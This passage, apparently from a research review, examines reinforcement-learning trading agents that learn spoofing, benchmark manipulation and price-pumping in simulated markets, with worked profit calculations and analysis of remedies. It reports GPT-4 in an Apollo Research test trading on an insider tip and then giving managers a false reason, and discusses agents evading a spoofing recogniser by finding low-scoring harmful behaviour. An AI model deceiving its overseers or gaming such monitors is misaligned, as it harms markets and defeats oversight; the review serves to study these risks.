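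A regime change can make the forecaster wrong as well as the policy. A forecaster that had learned the trend in the example would keep predicting it, and planning would make the agent bet on it more heavily. In the tests, the forecasters trained on prices that ended a full year before each test year began, so their training data lacked any pattern that first appeared during that gap or the test year.

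### Can a few crises show that a remedy works?

These tests cover thousands of daily prices but very few large regime changes, so a sceptic can argue that historical data cannot validate any of the remedies. A method with only a 50% chance of coping with each crisis still has a 12.5% chance of coping with three in a row. If researchers try eight such methods on the same three crises, on average one will cope with all three.

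Strong evidence that a method can handle regime changes would take decades to collect. It would have to cope with 14 independent crises in a row before we could conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that its success rate is above 80%. If a large regime change happens every five years, that would take 70 years, and markets would have changed almost completely by then.

Testing a method in many markets, as Wood and colleagues did with 50 contracts, helps show how it handles changes that affect one market at a time. But a crisis such as the pandemic hits most markets at once, so 50 contracts in March 2020 provide far fewer than 50 independent tests. Smaller regime changes happen more often than crises, and a method that repeatedly fails on them is unlikely to be useful. Success with small changes is weaker evidence about large ones, which may involve losses that the agent has never encountered.

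In a simulation, researchers can create as many regime changes as they want and know exactly when each one happens. This lets them measure detection delays and false alarms directly, which is rarely possible with historical prices. The results depend on whether the simulated changes resemble real ones, and researchers must choose those changes without knowing what the next real one will be.

The sceptic's argument also applies to leaving an agent unchanged, since the same short history is the only evidence that its policy will keep working. An owner who trusts none of the remedies can limit the damage by trading with less money or stopping after a fixed loss. Neither requires identifying the new regime. In the example, a 15% drawdown limit would also stop a working policy about once every 3.6 years. In a real market, the price can jump past the limit before the agent can sell.

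## Why can manipulating prices be the most profitable policy?

An agent that cannot affect prices can profit only by predicting them. Once its trades move prices, it can also profit by moving them in its own favour.

Under the most common reward, the change in the account's value, an agent can gain from pushing up a price even before it sells anything. In the order book from the first section, a market order for 500 shares costs $585.99 a share on average and raises the mid price by 8 cents, to about $585.72. Suppose the agent already owns 10,000 shares, which its simulator values at the mid price. The order adds $800 to the value of those shares and loses about $140 on the new ones, so the agent's reward is about $660.

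This gain is unrealized. When the agent sells, its own orders push the price back down, so later rewards are negative. Manipulation is profitable only if the agent can avoid losing the gain this way.

### Three forms of manipulation

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys a stock, drives up its price with more buying or false news, and then sells the stock for a profit. The victims are people who take the rise as a sign of real demand and buy at the inflated price.

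Spoofing misleads people with orders instead of trades, as in the earlier example of false sell orders. If those orders lead other traders to lower their own offers by 2 cents, an agent that buys 1,000 shares saves $20. The false orders cost nothing unless somebody accepts them before the agent cancels them.

In benchmark manipulation, the agent profits from a separate contract whose payout depends on a published reference price, such as the day's closing price. Suppose the contract gains $10,000 for every $1 rise in the mid price, measured at a fixed moment. Just before that moment, the agent places the 500-share order, which raises its payout by $800. If it later sells the shares at the original bid of $585.33, it loses about $330 on them but still makes about $470 overall. The victims are the other party to the contract and anyone else who relies on the benchmark. *A Framework for the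 Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) calls this kind of trading "uneconomic" because the trades make no sense on their own.

### When does a round trip make money?

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. A round trip is a series of purchases and sales that leaves the trader with the same holdings as before. The definition does not refer to intent or deception. The trader in their model knows nothing special about the stock's value, so the profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price.

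They prove that such trips can be ruled out only if permanent impact is linear, meaning that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. The proof assumes that the same impact rule applies at all times and that the trader can trade often enough. Temporary impact can take other shapes.

The proof shows how to exploit any rule that isn't linear. If purchases move the price more than sales do, the trader can buy the same quantity m times and then sell it m times. The gain grows with the square of m and the costs grow more slowly, so the trader profits if m is large enough. If large orders move the price less per share than small ones, the trader can buy in small pieces and sell in large blocks. Under a linear rule, selling any quantity exactly undoes the rise that buying it caused, however the trader divides the orders.

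Even linear impact can be exploited if its strength changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a stock starts at $10. Each share bought in the first two periods raises the price by $1, but trades in the third period don't move it. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12 can then sell both at $12, making $1. In *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024) estimated the impact of trades in Microsoft shares in June 2021 and found that it varied considerably within the day. They show that manipulation can be profitable in a standard model if impact changes fast enough.

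### Twenty purchases and one sale

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market with nonlinear permanent impact. Buying v shares permanently raises the price by

f(v) = θ × v^δ

and selling lowers it by the same formula. The buyer pays the price from before the trade plus a temporary cost of κv per share, and a seller receives that much less. The agent makes 21 trades and must end with no shares.

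Suppose it buys a shares twenty times and then sells all 20a at once. The first purchase takes place at the original price, the second at a price higher by f(a), the third at a price higher by 2f(a), and so on. The agent therefore pays 190 × a × f(a) more than it would have at the original price. By the time of the sale the price has risen by 20f(a), which brings in an extra 400 × a × f(a). Temporary costs are 20κa² for the purchases and 400κa² for the sale. The expected gain is

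210 × a × f(a) − 420 × κ × a²

The large sale also lowers the price, but only after the agent has been paid.

Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ at 0.0001, κ at 0.0003 and δ at 0.1. With purchases of 0.07 (in arbitrary units), the raised price brings in about 0.0011 and trading costs take 0.0006, leaving a gain of about 0.0005. Buying in 18 equal steps and selling in three would roughly double the gain, because splitting the sale reduces its temporary cost.

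If δ is 1, both terms grow with a² and the trip loses 0.105a² at every size. Palmari and colleagues show that a linear version of this model is safe if its coefficients are constant and κ is more than half of θ, and here it is six times that. If δ is below 1, costs shrink faster than the benefit of the raised price as the trades get smaller, so a small enough trip always makes money. This table keeps θ and κ the same and shows the best size for the trip:

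| δ | Best size of each purchase | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00001 |
| 0.891 | 0.00000004 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | none | none |

### Can an agent find the trip?

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG agent for 500 episodes of 21 trades each. It observed only the time, its holdings and the price. By the end of training, it bought in each of the first twenty steps and sold everything in the last, because it had to finish with no shares.

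They compared it with a trader who knew the formulas but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders, and who then calculated the best strategy as if the estimates were exact. Two further strategies used the true values. One could choose only two trade sizes, one for buying and one for selling, while the other could vary the size of every trade.

The table shows the average final cash in 1,000 simulated tests, in units of 0.0001. For the first three methods, the brackets contain the p-value. Tsaknaki and colleagues refitted the estimated models 100 times, and for these models the brackets contain the share of repetitions in which the result differed significantly from zero.

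| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, any trade sizes | 48 (0.58) | 25 (0.11) | 23 (0.02) |
| True values, two trade sizes | 32 (0.48) | 14 (0.07) | 13 (0.01) |
| DDPG, 500 episodes | 11 (0.40) | 5 (0.01) | 5 (0.001) |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 (33%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (36%) |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 (46%) | −2,562 (34%) | −1,071 (54%) |

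No method made a significant profit at the highest volatility, and only DDPG did at the middle level. The paper's text also describes the profits of the two-size strategy and the model estimated from 5,000 orders as significant at the middle level, but the two-size strategy's p-value is 0.07, and chance alone would produce significant results in about 5% of repetitions. At the lowest volatility, the model estimated from 5,000 orders earned more on average than DDPG.

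DDPG's profits were statistically significant because they varied little. The strategies that used the true values earned more on average but took bigger positions. If DDPG's purchases were equal in size, the spread of its results implies that it bought about 0.05 per step at all three volatilities. Even at the highest volatility, the expected gain from buying that amount is only about 0.00045, and distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 37,000 tests, not 1,000.

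The highest volatility may also be too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues used Microsoft's volatility in April 2018 to calculate a typical price movement of 0.0168 over the duration of a large order, but their simulation applies that figure to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the middle level. However, they had scaled θ and κ to match the higher figure.

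The estimated models lost so much because their errors led to very large trades. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, the standard error of κ was more than five times its true value. A trader who underestimates κ may trade up to the limit of 15 per step, and one trade of that size costs 0.0675, over a hundred times what the twenty-purchase trip earns. A more cautious trader would allow for this uncertainty and trade less, so the comparison makes DDPG look better than it should. The paper also gives only one DDPG result per volatility, so we can't tell how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

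### What did the reward pay for?

The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues print for each trade is not the agent's profit:

r = S × v − κ × v²

Here S is the price and v is positive for a purchase. Buying costs money, but this formula adds the purchase price to the reward, so it does not reward the profit on the round trip. Over all 21 trades, it gives the profitable trip a negative total. If the forced sale at the end does not count, it rewards the agent for buying as much as it can. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculate that the purchase with the highest immediate reward is S/(2κ), which exceeds the limit of 15 at any price above 0.009.

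In an appendix they reverse the sign of the first term:

r = −S × v − κ × v²

This is close to the real cash flow, and the agent trained on it sold first and bought back at the end. Buying first is just as profitable before discounting, because the model treats purchases and sales alike, but the discount factor of 0.99 favours selling first. At a constant price of 1, selling a share and buying it back twenty steps later has a discounted value of about 0.18, far more than the agent could gain by moving the price.

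In this market, any policy that keeps buying the same amount, below about 0.137 per purchase, and must sell everything at the end will make money. The agent could therefore have found a profitable round trip without learning anything about its effect on prices. The printed formulas also don't explain why its purchases were small, so the code may have used a different reward. The tests show that a trained policy profited from its own price impact in a simulation, but they are weaker evidence that rewarding profit taught it to do so. Training several agents on the actual cash flow, without discounting, would test this better.

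### Is the simulated market realistic?

An exponent of 0.1 is much lower than the usual measurements of lasting impact. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) studied 29,509 large orders in American stocks executed by Citigroup. They compared the price before each order with the price half an hour after its last trade and estimated an exponent of 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, which is close enough to 1 that they could not reject linear impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their ratios of volatility to impact on this study, but not their exponent. With an exponent of 0.891, the gain from the twenty-purchase trip practically disappears.

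Many other studies find that the impact of a large order grows with the square root of its total size. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) reports this pattern throughout the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, add that splitting the order into more pieces hardly changes its impact, partly because each piece's effect fades over time. In the simulated market, by contrast, an order split into twenty pieces moves the price about 15 times as far as the same order in one piece, and the trip profits from this difference.

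A square-root law does not by itself make manipulation possible. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) describes a model in which each share moves the price less the more the trader has already bought. When the trader sells, the price falls back along the same curve, so a round trip earns nothing.

The immediate impact of single trades does have lower exponents. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (Curato, Gatheral and Lillo, 2014) cites a study of New York stocks that found exponents of about 0.5 for small trades and 0.2 for large ones. But much of this impact is temporary. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2019) examined about 8 million large orders in American stocks and found that impact fell to about two thirds of its peak on average by the end of the day, then kept falling over the following weeks.

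Manipulation can still be profitable when price impact fades. Curato and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the cheapest way to buy a block of shares in a model where impact was nonlinear and faded over time. The resulting strategy alternated short bursts of buying with long periods of slow selling, and in some cases its expected cost was negative. They treated this "money machine" as a fault in the model, and adding the cost of the spread removed it.

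The simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no spread. If its starting price is 1, purchases of 0.07 raise the price by about 0.15% in total, which is close to the average spread of 0.14% in Almgren and colleagues' sample. Any spread above about 0.06% would make the twenty-purchase trip unprofitable at every size. The simulation also has a pricing formula in place of other traders, so the agent misleads nobody. If real markets do not follow that formula, the agent has only exploited an error in its simulator, and its owner would lose money by using it.

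### Does manipulation defeat itself?

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit Manipulation in Financial Markets?* (1991) that manipulation through ordinary trades is usually self-defeating. Manipulators' purchases raise the price they pay, and their later sales lower the price they receive. Unless the price reacts more strongly to the purchases than to the sales, they make no profit and still have to pay trading costs. Fischel and Ross also doubted that traders could easily move prices.

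The evidence from Tokyo weakens that second doubt. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled traders' identities to build artificial large orders from unrelated trades. These had the same average impact as real large orders, which suggests that purchases can raise a price even when the buyer knows nothing about the company.

The claim that buying and selling cancel out is stronger. Huberman and Stanzl's theorem supports it when permanent impact is linear and constant and temporary costs are high enough. But a trader may be able to push the price up more than down by buying when few shares are on offer and selling when the market can absorb more. Traders who follow trends may also keep buying after the manipulator stops, which lets the manipulator sell to them at the higher price. Huberman and Stanzl cite a 1992 model by Allen and Gale in which traders without inside information manipulate prices profitably.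 The opportunity persists in that model because each trader can trade only a limited amount.

Price movements can force some investors to trade. For example, a short seller whose losses grow too large may have to buy back the borrowed shares, which raises the price further. *Optimal attacks* shows that such forced trades can make manipulation profitable even in a market that passes Huberman and Stanzl's test.

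Fischel and Ross's argument does not apply in the same way to the other two forms of manipulation. Spoofers move the price with orders they don't intend to execute, so they may have no large position to sell afterwards. A benchmark manipulator can lose money on every share and still profit from the contract.

Where the argument does hold, a profit reward discourages manipulation, because an agent that tries to pump a stock loses money and learns to stop. This only happens if the training market responds realistically to the agent's trades. An agent trained in a faulty simulator may keep trying to manipulate real prices even though this loses money.

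## Have profit-seeking agents learned to manipulate simulated markets?

In several simulations, agents rewarded only for profit learned to manipulate the market by placing false orders or by trading at a loss to move a benchmark. Unlike the twenty-purchase market, most of the markets in this section contain traders who react to orders or messages. The results therefore depend on how the designers programmed those traders and which actions they gave the agent.

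### Manipulation as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants to build up holdings of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The market is a small grid with no other traders. Each square is a different mix of the two contracts, and the trader moves between squares by buying and selling. One square is blocked to represent a shortage of sellers. The trader can trade honestly, do nothing, or choose a manipulative version of any trade, which moves the obstacle elsewhere. Completed trades and manipulative actions each earn a reward of −1, and reaching the target portfolio earns a reward of 1.

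Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found the best policy by value iteration, which calculates the value of every state from the known rules, so the agent did not have to experiment. From one starting square, the agent can reach the target in two trades by manipulation, compared with four by honest trading.

They then raised the cost of manipulation to 4.53, and the best policy no longer included it. That figure makes sense if the target pays 1 at every later step. With their discount factor of 0.95, reaching the target is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Getting there from the starting square by four honest trades is worth 12.58 after costs. The manipulative route is worth 17.10 minus the cost of manipulating, so it is more profitable until that cost passes 4.52. An ordinary trade already costs 1, so the necessary fine is about 3.5. If regulators caught only one manipulation in ten, the fine would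 have to be about 35.

Making manipulation less reliable deterred it less than fines did. Even when manipulation moved the obstacle only 10% of the time, some manipulative actions remained among the best choices. But the designers supplied the manipulative actions and their benefits, so the model shows when manipulation is worthwhile, not whether an agent would discover it.

Takanobu Mizuta's *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020) addressed that question more directly. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best of many candidate strategies, in an artificial market that responded to its trades. The algorithm found market manipulation as a strategy, although Mizuta had not instructed it to look for manipulation.

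### Spoofing with ordinary orders

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) placed a reinforcement-learning agent in a larger simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made random offers around their own estimates of the stock's value, and another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their estimates. The last ten were fast traders that used the order book to predict the next price movement, and they predicted a rise when many buy orders were waiting.

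The agent used Q-learning and had six actions. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, replace that order, cancel all its orders, sell its shares, or do nothing. It observed up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. Its reward was the realised profit when it sold, minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange.

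Byrd wrote a spoofing strategy by hand. It buys shares, places large buy orders just below the best bid, waits for the order-book traders to push up the price, then sells its shares and cancels the false orders. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise this pattern and output a score between 0 and 1. In each of ten repetitions, the learning agents trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten.

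| Trader | Average daily profit | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent, only immediate purchases and sales | $405 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent, all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |

The last profit is for an agent whose waiting orders were for 2,500 shares. With 1,500 shares, the average profit was $120,997. Byrd concluded from the high scores and profits that the agent had learned to spoof. The agent also occasionally lost very large amounts, probably on days when other traders accepted its false orders.

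The agent kept only a small part of the money its victims lost. With orders of 2,500 shares, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7.0 million a day. Less than 1% of this went to the agent, and nearly all the rest went to the other thousand traders. These figures come from multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders in each group.

Byrd never rewarded spoofing as such, but the setup made it easy for the agent to find. The agent discovered a profitable sequence of actions that were harmless on their own. The hand-written spoofing policy used the same actions and observations as the agent, and Byrd had chosen them so that both honest trading and spoofing could make money. The agent observed seven yes-or-no facts, which give at most 128 situations, so it had no more than 768 values to learn. Its messages also reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, over 600 times faster than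 the quickest order-book trader's, which helped it cancel orders before anyone accepted them.

### Losing money to move a benchmark

A benchmark manipulator profits from a separate contract tied to the benchmark, so it doesn't need to mislead other traders. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price, the total paid in all trades divided by the number of units traded. The manipulator also held a contract that gained 40 for every rise of 1 in the benchmark in some runs, and for every fall of 1 in others.

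In this first version, the designers wrote the manipulator's strategy. The manipulator calculated an ordinary trader's price and moved it up or down by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, in a market where the security was worth about 100,000. The ordinary traders could also choose among five strategies. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader can gain by switching strategy, and in every market they studied they found one in which the manipulator moved its prices by 2,500.

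*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) included strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the agent's trading profit but raised its profit from an outside contract by more. Parties on the other side of such contracts lost money, even if they never traded in the market. The designers gave the agent the contract and an incentive to profit from it, but the manipulation did not require any trader in the market to misread an order.

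Suppose the manipulator overpays by d on v units, and the whole market trades V units during the benchmark period. The manipulator loses v × d on these purchases and raises the average price by v × d / V. If its contract covers H units, it gains H × v × d / V, which exceeds the loss only if H is greater than V. The manipulation is therefore profitable only if the contract covers more units than the whole market trades, unless the manipulator's orders also change the prices that other people pay. So benchmarks are most vulnerable when they depend on little trading but determine payments on large contracts.

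### When is spoofing a market maker's best policy?

Byrd's result came from one algorithm in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead derived a market maker's best policy mathematically and assumed that a good learning algorithm would find it.

Their order book has three conditions. It is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best ask, sell-heavy in the opposite case, and neutral otherwise. The model has no individual traders, only probabilities that an order fills in each condition. At each step the market maker can post a limit order for one share, post a large limit order, trade one share immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before the next step. The reward is

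r = change in wealth − α × q²

where q is the number of shares the market maker holds (negative if it is short) and α sets the penalty for holding them. Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as a large limit order on one side of the book followed by a limit order on the other. No single action counts as spoofing.

Their estimates for Cisco shares in April 2023 show why the sequence can help. An offer to sell has a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds when the book is sell-heavy and a 17.7% chance when it is buy-heavy. Suppose the book is sell-heavy and the market maker has one share to sell. If it offers the share for two five-second steps and the book stays sell-heavy, the share sells 13.0% of the time. If it instead places a large buy order in the first step and offers the share in the second, the share sells 17.7% of the time, provided the buy order makes the book buy-heavy. However,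 somebody accepts the buy order 18.5% of the time, which leaves the market maker with an extra share.

A market maker that strongly dislikes holding shares will avoid the risk of its large order filling, so spoofing becomes more attractive as this dislike (α) weakens. Sometimes the market maker even prefers the large order to fill, because it can then sell the new share quickly and earn the spread. In an example with Amazon shares, spoofing was the best policy only when the market maker had this preference.

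Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is the best policy for some values of α if fill probabilities meet certain conditions. Offers to sell must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and offers to buy must show the opposite pattern. In a buy-heavy book, an offer to sell must also be more likely to fill than an offer to buy, and the reverse must hold in a sell-heavy book. They report that six large Nasdaq stocks met these conditions at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds, although their figures contain one exception, a difference of 0.01 percentage points for Tesla at one second.

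The Nasdaq test measured fill probabilities without having an agent trade on Nasdaq, so it assumes that other traders respond to a false imbalance as they do to a real one. The main model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book and that at most one share of the order can fill. The second assumption makes spoofing much safer than it would be for a trader who might have to buy the full amount. When Cartea and colleagues allowed large orders to fail at tilting the book, their conditions still held for most of the stocks at failure rates of 20% to 50%. For Cisco and Intel, the conditions held only up to a failure rate of between 4% and 20%, depending on the interval.

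### Two market makers that spoof together

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers in the same order book. If both place large orders on opposite sides, the effects cancel out. If only one places them, both market makers can benefit from the resulting imbalance. Neither had information about the other's holdings or an instruction to cooperate.

When the agents trained separately and then traded Cisco shares, starting with no inventory, each spoofed about 41 times in 50 half-second steps. Fewer than 0.02% of their large orders conflicted. Spoofing this often would probably attract attention on a real exchange, but the model has no regulator or fines.

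In another version, the market makers kept learning while they traded together. In the Cisco simulations with one-second steps, when both began with four shares to sell, the first market maker stopped spoofing. The second spoofed 13 times on average, and the first could use the tilt its spoof orders created. Cartea and colleagues describe this as coordination.

It is harder to say whether a second learner increases total spoofing. The figures for each market maker trading alone differ for identical situations, so they appear to be in the wrong columns. The cooperation also depends on the assumption that the two market makers' orders never compete to be filled first.

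### Learning what to post

Manipulators can also move prices with words. In 2025, Byrd let the TD3 agent from the earlier overfitting test post on social media as well as trade. The agent chose the tone of its posts, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a language model wrote them. Byrd also added one trader alongside the replayed Nasdaq orders. This trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their overall tone. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio value, and it had no information about what the tone setting did.

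With both traders in the market, the agent earned an average of $533 a day without posting and $803 a day when it could post, about 50% more. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to influence the other trader.

The evidence for this is weak. The agent was tested on the same hour of prices it trained on. The results also varied so much that the $270 increase is only about 1.4 standard errors if the trials are independent. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per day, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from trades with the replayed orders, which could not react to the posts. Byrd also doesn't report whether the agent posted positive messages when it owned shares and negative ones when it was short. Posting that way would be more direct evidence of a pump-and-dump.

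A language model can also break trading rules without any training on trading profits. In 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of simulated trading for a fictional company, under pressure to improve results. The model received an inside tip about a merger and often traded on it, although it had been told that the company's managers disapproved of insider trading. It then usually gave the managers a false reason for the trade. The experiment tested illegal trading and deception, not price manipulation.

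### Spoofing in liquid markets

In a liquid market, people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested spoofing in nine simulated markets with different liquidity. Each market had a market maker and 24 other traders, half of whom ignored the order book. The other half used recent orders to estimate which prices would attract a trade, so a large false order could lead them to bid too much.

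The designers built the spoofing into the agent. Each time it entered the market, it automatically placed a false order to buy 200 units just below the best bid. The agent, trained with PPO, chose only the price at which it offered one unit for sale, and its reward was the change in the value of its cash and holdings. Gu and colleagues compared it with two simpler strategies, one of which used the best fixed selling price for each market.

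All three strategies made money in all nine markets, but spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid ones. The best fixed price was 10 ticks (minimum price steps) above the security's estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. A market maker that offers many units near their true value limits spoofing. Its offers are evidence against the false demand, and they are often cheaper than the spoofer's, so buyers accept them first.

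Speed mattered more in liquid markets. When the spoofer entered about every 50 steps instead of every 167, its profit rose by 34.5% in the most liquid market and by 12.6% in the least liquid one. In Cartea and colleagues' theoretical model, liquidity also reduces the profit from spoofing, which stops being worthwhile as the spread approaches zero. But their six Nasdaq stocks are among the most heavily traded in the world and still met the conditions for spoofing, so liquidity does not necessarily remove the profit.

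### Were the victims built to be fooled?

A sceptic can object that these agents only learned to exploit traders whom the designers had made exploitable. In Byrd's spoofing experiment, nine of the ten order-book traders lost an average of $757,000 a day each when the agent used orders of 2,500 shares, yet they never changed their trading rule. A real firm with such losses would change its program or go out of business. The trader in the social-media experiment also followed the posts uncritically, and Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning agent that could discover when to ignore them.

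Real trading programs do use the order book, however. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which imbalances between buy and sell orders were a key input for algorithmic trading firms. In their Nasdaq data, traders bought about 33 Apple shares a second by market order when the book was buy-heavy and about 9 when it was sell-heavy. News may have caused some of this difference by affecting both the book and the purchases, so the difference doesn't measure how traders would respond to a false order.

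Human spoofers have also deceived traders in real markets. Gu and colleagues describe Navinder Sarao, an independent trader who placed $200 million of orders that bet on a fall in the market, then changed or cancelled them 19,000 times. He made about $40 million. Firms that know about spoofing may still be unable to ignore the order book, because most of the orders in it are real.

The objection is weaker for benchmark manipulation. The traders in Shearer and colleagues' market could choose their strategies in response to the manipulator, but manipulation was still profitable. The people who lost money held contracts tied to the benchmark and could not protect themselves by trading differently in that market.

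These replies show that real markets offer opportunities for manipulation, but they don't show that a learning agent would find them. Sarao knew what he was looking for, whereas an agent would have to discover the pattern by trial and error, losing money while it experimented, from responses that are probably much weaker and less regular than those in the simulations. The simulated profits are also a poor guide to the size of real ones. The experiments do show that an agent can learn to manipulate even when its designer never instructs it to.

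### Lowering the reward for spoofing

Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to stop the agent from spoofing. Both rely on Θ (theta), the recogniser's score for the agent's last 20 messages to the exchange. The first method reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = r × (1 − Θ)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as only $100. The second method, called action re-ranking, changes the agent's choices directly. Before each choice, the recogniser scores the recent history with each possible action added. The agent then multiplies that action's estimated value by 1 − Θ. Byrd's agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its estimated value. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the first 73% of the time. If the first action has a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0, the first action drops to a value of 0.2 and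 is picked 31% of the time.

When an action's estimated value is negative, the multiplication has the unwanted effect of raising it. For example, a value of −2 with a score of 0.9 becomes −0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to choose that action. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid this.

The table shows the combined daily losses of the ten order-book traders, calculated from Byrd's averages.

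| Agent | Daily profit | Score | Order-book traders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six actions, no remedy | $61,764 | 0.755 | $7,024,000 |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $786,000 |
| Re-ranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $768,000 |
| Hand-written honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | $13,000 |

The two methods reduced the agent's profit by 68% and 65%. They also eliminated its rare, very large losses and cut the order-book traders' losses by almost 90%. Byrd concluded that the agents earned respectable profits without learning to spoof.

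But the agents with these remedies still earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, and the order-book traders lost about sixty times as much as they did alongside that policy. The agents may have spoofed occasionally, or moved prices in ways that the recogniser did not count as spoofing. Byrd's results cannot separate these explanations because the experiment defines spoofing as a high score from the recogniser, so a low score doesn't show that an agent was harmless.

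The reward formula may also have penalized spoofing too little. At a score of 0.755, a daily profit of $61,764 still counts as about $15,100, far more than the honest policy's $517. The score would have to exceed 0.99 for spoofing to earn less reward than the honest policy. The policy the agent settled on was worth about $18,500 after the reduction. These figures are rough because scores and profits vary from trade to trade, but they may explain why the agent did not become fully honest.

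### Why a recogniser can miss new forms of spoofing

In a test on about 522,000 sequences, Byrd's recogniser missed one case of spoofing and wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences. However, all the spoofing examples in both training and the test came from variations of one hand-written strategy. The recogniser learned to distinguish that strategy from the other programs in the simulation, which is not the same as learning what makes an order misleading.

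The information a detector receives also limits what it can detect. Byrd's final version identified the hand-written spoofer using only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Fabre and Challet (2025) studied real cryptocurrency exchanges in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* and concluded that detection models are inadequate if they ignore how far an order is from the best price.

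Training makes these gaps more serious, and a recogniser that works well on existing traders can become less reliable once agents train against it. If an agent loses reward only when the recogniser gives a high score, it can earn more by finding profitable behaviour that scores low. Some of that behaviour will be honest, but some may be harmful conduct missing from the recogniser's examples. This can happen even if the agent has no information that the recogniser exists.

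Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser identifies, and recommends using several recognisers. That would cover more known forms of manipulation, but the recognisers could still all miss the same behaviour. A designer can also check for harm without a recogniser, by running the simulation with and without the agent and comparing other traders' losses. In Byrd's case, this comparison reveals a problem that is not apparent from the low scores.

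### Removing the means or the motive

A simpler remedy is to take away the actions that spoofing requires. Byrd's agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing had a spoofing score close to zero, made $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days. The restriction would be reasonable for an agent that makes a few simple trades, but a market maker has to place and cancel limit orders.

Market makers could instead face a higher penalty for holding shares. Cartea and colleagues prove that if the penalty α is high enough, spoofing is never the best policy for a market maker with shares to sell or a short position to close. But they note that a market maker will stop offering to trade if the penalty is too high. They do not show whether every stock has a penalty high enough to prevent spoofing but low enough for the market maker to remain useful.

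The designer can counter benchmark manipulation by leaving outside contracts out of the reward. In the earlier calculation, overpaying by d on v units then costs the agent v × d and earns it nothing, so training discourages it. This removes the motive for trading at a loss but does nothing about spoofing, which makes money within the market itself. It also creates a problem for firms with legitimate reasons to consider all their positions together. For example, an agent that cannot take account of a contract cannot choose trades to offset that contract's risk.

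The agent's training must also exclude indirect information about the contract. If the agent's owner trains many versions and keeps the one that earns the most for the whole firm, this selection still rewards benchmark manipulation, even though the reward formula omits the contract.

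## What happens when many learning agents trade with one another?

When several learning agents trade in the same market, each agent's experience depends on what the others do. As a result, they may learn to compete less, so that all of them earn more at other investors' expense. Economists call this collusion, even when there is no agreement. Agents may also learn similar habits and sell at the same time, which deepens a fall in prices and costs their owners money.

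### A market with two informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning agents into a simulated market based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading on private information. In each period, the market trades a new security that pays out its value when the period ends. The value is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Two speculators know the exact value before they trade.

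Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value. Other investors ignore news about the value and simply sell more as the price rises above 1 and buy more as it falls below. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding a large position against the wish to keep the price close to the value. In the main version, the investors who ignore news take the other side of almost every order, and the price is very nearly

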